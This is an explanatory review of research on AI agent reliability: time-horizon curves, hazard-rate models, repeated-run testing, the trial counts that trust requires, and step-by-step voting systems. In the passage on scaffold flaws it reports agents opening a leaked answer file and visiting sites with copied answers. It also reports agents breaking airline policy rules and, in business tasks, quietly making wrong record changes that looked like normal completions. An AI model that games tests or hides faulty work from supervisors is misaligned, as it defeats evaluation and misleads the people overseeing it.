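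Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the models where Sinha and colleagues tested it. The Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. For models without reasoning, deleting old turns helped, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

The researchers also measured how many additions leading models could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent and never corrected, its result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and adding up numbers from a list is much simpler than most paid work. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Still, their experiment is good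 evidence that an agent's error rate can depend on what it has already done, and that training can change that dependence.

### Time horizons

Real tasks rarely have a known number of steps. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a given rate, such as 50%. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

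METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. It then runs each agent about six times per task and fits an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that h doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

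An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. It was like System A on most of these tasks and more like System B on the others.

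The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard each METR task was for 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

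### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a roughly constant hazard rate could explain METR's results. The hazard rate is an agent's chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given that it hasn't failed yet, with units measured in minutes of human working time. If this rate is constant, the agent's chance of success falls exponentially with task length, as in the formula for independent steps, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

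The model uses the 50% horizon to predict the horizon for any other success rate. The horizon for success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted third, given the noise in the data.

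A constant hazard rate would suggest that tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. If the hazard rate is constant and horizons keep doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon will reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, and each further nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) will take about two more years.

People didn't fit the constant hazard rate model. They had about a 50% success rate on 90-minute tasks, so the model predicted about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Perhaps people are better at fixing their mistakes. Ord also recognised that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern, and added in a footnote that mixing tasks of different difficulty could produce it in an agent's results too.

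### A hazard rate that falls

Ord changed his mind about the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying time to failure. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the scale and k the shape. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1.

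Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every AI model. Ord found this consistency more persuasive than the better fit, since an extra parameter always improves the fit. He puts the typical value of k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

For the same 50% horizon, an agent with a falling hazard rate succeeds more often than one with a constant rate on tasks longer than that horizon, but less often on shorter tasks, because more of its failures come early. With a shape parameter of 0.7, the horizon for success rate p is (ln(p)/ln(0.5))^(1/0.7) times the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is then about 1/420 of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/69 under a constant hazard rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of less than a minute and a half, rather than almost nine minutes.

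The table compares these predictions with METR's curve, whose slope is set to give the same 80% horizon as the Weibull. That horizon is in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues measured.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1/69 | 1/690 |
| Weibull, shape 0.7 | 1/5 | 1/15 | 1/420 | 1/11,400 |
| METR's curve | 1/5 | 1/13 | 1/210 | 1/3,200 |

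*Each horizon is a fraction of the 50% horizon.*

The last two rows agree at 80% and nearly agree at 90%, so it would be hard to tell them apart using measurements in that range. At 99.9% they differ by a factor of more than three. When Hamilton fitted both curves to the actual data, the gap was much larger. The Weibull's 99% horizon was only a twentieth as long as that of METR's curve. METR's curve fitted slightly better, but Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible before taking the data into account. He called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

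METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because, it says, an accurate figure would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also depend heavily on methodological choices and on any broken tasks. If one task in 100 has a faulty scoring program, a perfect agent will appear to be only 99% reliable. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% ones, but their current length can't be worked out from that pace alone.

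Mistakes on easy tasks affect even the middle of the curve. In a research note for METR, Alexander Barry recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Despite the better record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. METR's curve is built to show near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make it flatter everywhere. Barry also tried a range of other reasonable curves, and the estimates for this model varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and 2 at 80%.

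A fitted curve is useful for summarising an agent's results over many tasks and for comparing agents on the same suite. But it is a poor test of whether an agent is reliable enough to work unsupervised, because its estimate at 99% reliability depends mostly on the chosen shape of the curve. METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the curve is less trustworthy for very long tasks too.

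### Why the curve can't show what happens within a task

METR's curve compares different tasks, but Hamilton and Ord read it as describing what happens while an agent works on one task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this reading is unjustified, building on a footnote by Ord about mixed difficulty.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a constant 1% chance of failure per minute (the hazard rate), and half are hard, with a constant 10% chance. On very short tasks, the average hazard rate is 5.5%. On 60-minute tasks, the agent succeeds on about 55% of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones, so nearly all its successes are on easy tasks and the apparent hazard rate falls to about 1%. The hazard rate for all the tasks together therefore appears to fall with task length, although it is constant within each task.

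Zhao proves that, when tasks may differ in difficulty like this, a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6. It could be 1 or even 2, and a shape of 2 would mean that the agent becomes more likely to fail as a task goes on. A larger sample of tasks wouldn't narrow this down, because all of these shapes are compatible with the same curve.

Comparing how often an agent passes a task twice in a row (pass^2) with how often it passes once gives information about the hazard rate within tasks that a curve based on single runs lacks, because both runs share the task's difficulty. Suppose an agent passes a task of length t and difficulty Z with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where s is a fixed scale and k determines how the hazard rate changes during the task. Two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k), which is also the chance of passing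 once on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for every value of Z and so for any mixture of difficulties. If the hazard rate is constant (k = 1), an agent should pass one-hour tasks twice in a row as often as it passes two-hour tasks once. If k is 2, the matching length is only about 85 minutes.

When Zhao applied this method to METR's data, no version of the main analysis gave clear evidence of a falling hazard rate, and some gave evidence of a rising one. When Zhao used pairs of runs from different batches, all five leading models in METR's older data showed a rising rate, as did three of the five that could be analysed this way in the newer data. But none of the ten leading models showed a rising rate when Zhao restricted the newer data to tasks that people had timed.

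These results also assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Long tasks may come with longer instructions or more files, which could make their early steps harder. METR's data record only whether each run succeeded in the end, so researchers usually can't tell from them whether the early steps were harder. If they were, an agent's hazard rate will appear to rise within tasks when the longer tasks were harder from the start.

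### Four experiments with the same steps at two lengths

Zhao tested that assumption by giving models the same problem at two lengths. Each problem starts with a number and two lists of coefficients. At each step, the model multiplies the current value by an entry from one list and adds an entry from the other. The 24-step version is the first 24 steps of the 48-step version, so if length makes no difference, a model should do equally well on those steps in both.

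Zhao registered the plans for four experiments in advance. Each used 100 new problems, with eight runs of every problem at each length. The first three used Qwen3-8B and the last used gpt-oss-20b, both small open models with reasoning turned on.

| Experiment | Lengths compared | Fall in runs with every shared step right |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 24 and 48 steps | 15.5 points |
| Replication, two sampling settings | 24 and 48 steps | 14.0 and 12.8 points |
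| Separating the causes | 24 and 48 steps | 9.5 points |
| Second model | 48 and 96 steps | 31.5 points |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In the replication, at the model's recommended settings, 1.8% of runs that were still correct after step 18 failed in steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, and 13.4% did when it continued for another 24 steps.

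The third experiment tested whether the longer lists or the request for more answers caused the fall in accuracy. Zhao gave the model lists for 48 steps but asked for only the first 24 values. On Qwen3-8B, the longer lists accounted for most of the fall, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt, and asking for more steps had little effect. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the fall, and asking for more steps clearly mattered too. Some of the fall on gpt-oss-20b came from runs that gave no readable answer, but the fall was still at least 22.8 points when Zhao counted all those runs as correct.

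The runs also directly tested how the hazard rate changes within a task. If it stays constant or falls, the chance of getting through 48 steps should be at least the square of the chance of getting through 24. In the pilot, the chance of getting through 48 steps was on average about 50 percentage points below that square. For gpt-oss-20b, tested at 48 and 96 steps, the gap was about 13 points. So errors occurred at a higher rate in the second half of at least some problems, the opposite of what the falling curves had suggested about agents.

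Zhao's results show that the assumption can fail by a wide margin. They come from two small models doing arithmetic, so they can't establish how a leading agent behaves on a day of software work, and Zhao doesn't claim they do. Anyone who infers a hazard rate from a horizon curve therefore needs evidence that the assumption holds for the tasks in question. Testers could collect this evidence with little effort by giving agents the same work at two lengths and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed point.

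In the third experiment, Zhao also gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24. Its error rate fell back to about its level on the first 24 steps of a short task. Starting again shortened the lists and also removed the model's earlier reasoning, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. It also relied on someone supplying the correct value at step 24, which an agent working alone would have to find and check for itself.

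## What repeated testing of current agents finds

The most direct way to find out whether an agent's failures are fixed or random is to give it the same tasks several times. Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They also varied the test conditions, for instance by rewording the requests. They presented the work at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

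### Twelve measures from safety engineering

The researchers looked at industries where failures can kill people, including aviation, nuclear power and car-making, and found four recurring concerns. Flight software has to do the same thing every time (consistency). Aircraft sensors have to work in extreme temperatures and turbulence (robustness). Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor could fail (predictability), and aviation regulators set the strictest limits on the most severe failures (safety). They turned these four concerns into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

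| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether runs of the same task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines the two |
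| Safety | How often the agent breaks no rules, and how serious its violations are |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The researchers measure outcome consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds every time or fails every time scores 1. Four successes in five runs give (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. The researchers then average the scores over all tasks. System A, which always fails on the same ten tasks, would score 1, and System B, which fails at random on 10% of runs, would score about 0.71 with five runs per task.

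The agents attempted two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Answers must match the correct ones exactly, and people typically get more than 90% right. In the airline tasks from *τ-bench*, an agent deals with a simulated customer, follows the airline's policies and changes bookings in a database, which must end up in the correct state. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

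According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off random sampling where the model allowed it, which may make the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. They had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five ways, as a hurried user might, with typos and abbreviations. They also made 20% of tool calls fail at first and changed details in the data, such as "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

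### How much results vary between runs

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, gives outcome consistency scores between 0.55 and 0.87, averaged over the two sets of tasks. The preprint's scores were lower because its formula gave zero to any task with mixed results. The researchers corrected the mistake after four readers spotted it.

Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA and *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 together show that GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 on GAIA. With five runs, a task with mixed results loses either 0.64 or 0.96 of a point, so GPT-5.5 must have had mixed results on at least four in ten questions. It scored 0.83 on the 26 airline tasks, which means it had mixed results on about five of them.

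Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action in a different order on each run, which makes their work harder to audit. GPT-5.5's resource score of 0.61 on GAIA means measures such as time and cost typically varied between runs by about half their average.

Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in outcome consistency over 24 months, partly because the formula gives full marks to an agent that fails a task every time. On GAIA, the least accurate agent was right 12.9% of the time and the most accurate 79.2%, yet both scored 0.84 for consistency. A user would probably find the stronger agent much more reliable, since these figures imply that the share of questions it solved on every run was at least 59%, compared with at most about 8% for the weaker one.

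A less accurate agent can also get a higher overall score. An agent with 25.7% accuracy on GAIA scored 0.82 for reliability, ahead of GPT-5.5's 0.79. This makes sense if the score describes only how an agent fails, but a company choosing an agent also needs to know how often it fails. GPT-5.5's inconsistency is still a real problem, since it ranked fifth of the 15 agents in accuracy on GAIA but third from last in outcome consistency.

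Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but not necessarily slowly in absolute terms. In their plain-language account, Rabanser and colleagues note that a straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect progress to stay linear, because they think each further nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) will be hard to achieve.

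### Faults and rewording

Most agents lost little accuracy when tools failed or data formats changed, but the fault test was mild compared with a real outage, which can last for hours. In the code that Rabanser and colleagues describe, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail about 10% of the time, so only around 2% of calls returned an error to the agent.

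Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more. On GAIA, agents kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy when given hurried versions of the instructions, and the agent with the best overall reliability kept 77%. On the airline tasks, most leading models lost very little accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's tools leave few ways to act on a misunderstanding, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question may start a completely different web search.

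Paraphrasing a task without changing its difficulty is hard. In one of the researchers' examples, the agent has to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In a reworded version, it has to find the population of Paris, which saves it a step. Rewordings that accidentally help would make agents look more robust than they are, and ones that drop a detail would make them look less robust.

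### Confidence and broken rules

Three pages of Princeton University's dashboard give the scores of an early model and two recent ones on the same 26 airline tasks: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
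| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| No rules broken | 36% | 95% | 94% |

Calibration improved greatly, but this may be weak evidence that the models' self-knowledge improved. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would have scored about 0.31, 0.70 and 0.90 at these three levels of accuracy, very close to the real scores. The newer models may simply have become accurate enough to justify the confidence that the old one already expressed.

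Results on GAIA are better evidence of progress. The best-calibrated agent was right 68.5% of the time and scored 0.97 for calibration. It would have scored only about 0.79 if it had always reported 90% confidence. The results are less encouraging for discrimination, the ability to be more confident about right answers than wrong ones. The most accurate agent on GAIA scored 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than chance, so its confidence would be of little use for deciding which answers to check.

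Rule-breaking has fallen sharply, with Claude 3 Haiku breaking at least one rule on 64% of the airline tasks and GPT-5.5 on about 6%. The rules covered checking a customer's identity, charging and refunding the right amounts, and making only changes the customer had asked for. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation across all the models. GPT-5.5's remaining violations were not trivial, averaging 0.6 on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a severe one as 1.

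With only 26 tasks, small differences in the table mean very little. The rise in outcome consistency from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 corresponds to one fewer task with mixed results. The sample may also be smaller than the paper implies. An accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs per task, but no number of successes in 130 runs, or five per task, gives that figure.

### Weaknesses of the study

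Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. They used two sets of tasks and only one scaffold for each, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. A language model of uncertain reliability judged safety. The choice of measures and the equal weights are subjective. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, adds that some of the twelve measures may rise and fall together, in which case the overall score counts the same property twice. The reviewer also wanted guidance on how to weight the measures for different uses, since a bank cares more about a wrong payment than about variable running costs.

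The scaffold can also distort an agent's results. While checking their GAIA set-up, the researchers found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and that some went straight to websites with copies of them. They also found that missing software had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. They fixed these problems before publishing the final results. Repeating the tests would never have exposed them, because they produce consistent results, whether success from a leaked answer or failure from a broken tool.

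### Newer models

In late November 2026 the Princeton dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, none newer than mid-2026. Other researchers have since run newer models repeatedly, though mostly without changing the conditions.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as refunds, insurance claims and software access requests, and ran each task 20 times. A program checked the final state of the company's records and rejected any run that made a wrong or unnecessary change. Many failed runs ended normally after making valid changes to the records, so nothing in the agent's replies or its tools' responses would have alerted a supervisor.

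*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports results from eight runs of auditing tasks, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports results from five runs of 50 desktop computer tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four near-identical versions and counted a family as reliably solved only if a model answered every version correctly in all four runs.

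| Source | Model | Runs | One run succeeds | All runs succeed | All runs, if failures were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | almost 0 |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 44% | 13% | 0.1% |
| *cua-speedrun* | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 87% | 80% | 49% |
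| Kelly and colleagues | Average of top five | 16 | 96–98% | 86% | about 61% |

*The last column assumes that every task is equally hard and that runs fail independently.*

Every model in the table did far better over repeated runs than it would have if its failures were random. Claude Opus 5 completed about 241 of the 507 business tasks on all 20 attempts. But success on many other tasks varied from run to run. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 44% of the auditing tasks every time, 43% only sometimes, and 13% never. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for a Claude Sonnet model, which passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 of them every time.

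Some of this variation may come from the tests. *τ-bench* and the business tasks use simulated customers whose replies can differ between runs, so an agent may face a slightly different conversation each time. This makes the agent look less consistent than it is, though it matters little to an airline, whose real customers vary much more.

GPT-6 Astra's consistency varies greatly with the kind of work. Of the 50 desktop tasks, it earned full credit on all five runs for 40, on no runs for five, and on some runs for the other five. By the Princeton formula, its outcome consistency is about 0.94, higher than that of any agent on the dashboard. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of difficult programming work, it earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5, although the Claude model solved more tasks at least once. In auditing, however, GPT-6 Astra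 was much less consistent than Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash, with an accuracy of only 28%, also had more tasks that it solved on all eight runs than GPT-6 Astra did. A company therefore can't assume that a model that is consistent at one kind of work will be consistent at another.

A model's average score can also stay stable while its results on individual tasks vary widely. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1's scores on individual tasks varied more between runs of the whole test than any other model's, but the increases and decreases cancelled out, so its total score barely changed.

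Two of these newer studies are evidence against the view that greater ability does little for reliability. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests long sequences of dependent software requests, and the leading models' scores fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points when all five runs had to succeed. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose computer faults, moving to a stronger model raised the share of cases solved at least once in three runs by only two to seven points, but cut the share solved on some runs and not others from about a third to 7–8%. The Princeton conclusion looks too pessimistic for well-defined work with good tools. It fits auditing and open-ended research better, where even the best models succeed on many tasks only some of the time.

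Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier group had got it wrong, so their questions are harder for AI than ordinary easy ones. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower rate than the top models achieved on a single try across all versions. The results therefore do not prove that leading models fail at things any person can do. Four different people answered each question once, so there is no figure for how often one person would get all 16 right.

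### How many tests trust requires

If trials are independent, 20 successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that a system fails less than about 15% of the time. Suppose the system fails with probability q on each trial. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − q)^n. If that probability is below 5%, a tester who has seen n trials without a failure can reject q as too high, with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − q)^n equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on the failure rate of q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

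If Claude Opus 5 completed a task on all 20 runs, it could still fail that task about one time in seven, because the exact upper bound on the failure rate for n = 20 is 14%. By the same rule, showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one trial fails.

Rabanser and colleagues want three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%) for unsupervised high-stakes work. Demonstrating that would take between 3,000 and 300,000 trials without a failure. Running that many trials is feasible for software that can run thousands of copies at once. It is harder to write enough different, realistic tasks and grade them correctly. After an audit, Kelly and colleagues had to discard 115 of 251 families of easy questions for reasons such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key.

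Running the same tasks again measures consistency but doesn't solve this problem. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs but samples only 26 situations. If all 26 happened to be tasks that System A can do, it would pass every run and the test would miss its ten failures. Bounding the failure rate in real use requires new tasks drawn from that use.

Testing alone can't show that the most dangerous systems are reliable enough. Showing that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would require three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for a single system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running day and night. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded from calculations of this kind that statistical testing can't establish such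 low failure rates. They also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates together, because no feasible experiment could show that the programs fail independently.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that if someone with no prior knowledge of a system watches it run for some time without a failure, they should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without one. Predicting much further ahead requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works. Engineers have some of that knowledge for flight software, but much less for a language model.

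### Tests cover only the conditions tested

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the system. If 5% of an airline's customers write in a language missing from the tests, and the agent fails all of them, its real failure rate is at least 5%. But after 3,000 trials without a failure, the rule would put the rate below 0.1%. More trials of the same kind would lower the bound without making it more accurate. The drop in performance when GAIA tasks are simply reworded suggests that such gaps between tests and real use are common.

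Conditions also change after testing ends. *GardenBench* (2026) tests the same models on the same questions every day, because a test run once can't detect gradual changes in their answers. Other changes are abrupt, as when Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash before Kelly and colleagues could run their main tests. A company that had spent months collecting clean trials of the older model would have had results for a system it no longer used.

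For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues recommend retesting agents at regular intervals. A company can also check a random sample of incoming requests, so that the tests match actual use. But the sample covers only the requests received so far, and the company has to let the agent handle them, or at least draft responses, before it knows how reliable the agent is.

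## Experiments on splitting a task into small steps

Two earlier findings suggest that splitting up a long task might make models more reliable at it. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when the conversation already contains mistakes, and Zhao found that a model's error rate dropped back when it started the second half of a problem afresh from a correct value. Using a new model call for each part of the task keeps earlier mistakes out of the model's context. Splitting also lets a program check or vote on each part before the next one begins.

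*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that splits a task as finely as possible by making a separate model call for every step. The researchers tested it on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023 moves and 20 disks take 1,048,575. When earlier researchers asked leading models to write out the whole solution, the models usually managed five or six disks and almost always failed beyond that.

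### How MAKER works

MAKER follows the same procedure for each move:

1. A program sends a model the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It leaves out everything that happened earlier.
2. The model replies with one move and the position that results from it.
3. The program discards the reply if it is too long or in the wrong format, and asks again.
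4. It keeps collecting replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. (This k is a lead in votes and has nothing to do with the k in pass^k.)
5. It passes the winning position to the next call.

Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case for voting. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and vice versa, gives a mirror-image sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so the odds that the right answer wins are (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. The chance of getting all s steps right is therefore:

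(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With a 1% error rate, the odds on each step are 99^k to 1. The table applies this to the 20-disk puzzle.

| Lead required (k) | Steps that go wrong after voting | Chance of solving the puzzle | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost 0 | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | almost 0 | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.2 million |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.3 million |

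With k = 3, the system makes about one error in 970,000 steps, and the puzzle takes slightly more steps than that. Raising k to 4 cuts the error rate by another factor of 99, which makes success very likely.

A task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger, so the required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. The right answer gains an average of 2p − 1 votes on its rival per reply, so each step takes about k/(2p − 1) replies. The total number of calls is therefore about sk/(2p − 1), which grows in proportion to s log s.

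Voting would be far more expensive if each call handled many steps, because two replies count as votes for the same answer only if they match on every step. According to Meyerson and colleagues, giving each call m steps multiplies the cost by about 1/p^(m−1), where p is the chance of getting a single step right. With a 1% error rate per step, the cost is about 2.7 times as high for 100 steps per call and about 23,000 times as high for 1,000.

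### A million steps without an error

The researchers first measured several models' error rates on a sample of steps. The rates hardly changed as they added disks, and small models that answered without reasoning first did about as well as more advanced ones. The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, a cheap OpenAI model that got roughly one step in 1,000 wrong, and set k to 3. At that error rate, the formula gives about a 99.9% chance of success.

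MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error. One success is weak evidence about the chance of a second, but this run contained more than a million separate votes. If the steps fail independently, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about three votes in a million result in the wrong move.

However, every prompt included the strategy for solving the puzzle, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The researchers also decided in advance what counted as a step and what information each call needed. A short computer program could follow the same two rules perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, and say they wanted to study execution (carrying out a known plan) separately from insight (finding one). Their run is strong evidence that an error-prone model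 can carry out a known procedure for a very long time, but it didn't test whether the model could have devised the procedure.

In a small first experiment, AI agents had to work out how to split up multiplication problems. Some agents proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler parts, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. However, schoolchildren learn a standard way to split up a multiplication, and many jobs have no such method.

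### Discarding suspect replies

MAKER's program discarded replies of more than 750 tokens because a long reply to a simple question may mean that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. In one such reply, gpt-4.1-mini treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it. It therefore counted three legal moves when, under the strategy, there should have been only one, and its reasoning went back and forth until it reached the 2,048-token limit.

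Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long replies were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it did reduce the number of steps that went wrong repeatedly. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. Both votes were wrong much more often than that when the program accepted long replies and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of reply removed some of these repeated errors.

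It didn't remove them all, and step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The model often mistook the bottom disk of one stack for the top one, so it moved disk 13 onto a peg where disk 2 was on top. Fortunately, it wrote down the resulting position in two different ways. The program counted these as two different answers, which divided the mistaken votes and helped the right answer pull ahead. The researchers had no warning of this step. When they ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on a random sample of 10,000 steps earlier, it got no step wrong both times.

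### When errors cluster on a few steps

Voting makes a step more reliable only if the right answer is the most likely one. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbe, 2026) describes a puzzle where this condition fails. In Checkers Jumping, n red checkers stand on the left of a row and n blue ones on the right, with one empty cell between them. The player has to swap the two colours by sliding a checker forward into the empty cell or jumping it over one checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13, far fewer than MAKER's puzzle needs. As in MAKER, the researchers gave the model the strategy, and they asked for a move and the resulting board in each reply.

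Handling each step in a separate call worked much better than asking for the whole solution at once. It also beat a method that let the model make as many moves as it could, then restarted it from the latest board. Because that method also limited the context's length, shorter contexts can't fully explain the improvement, and isolating each step seems to help in itself.

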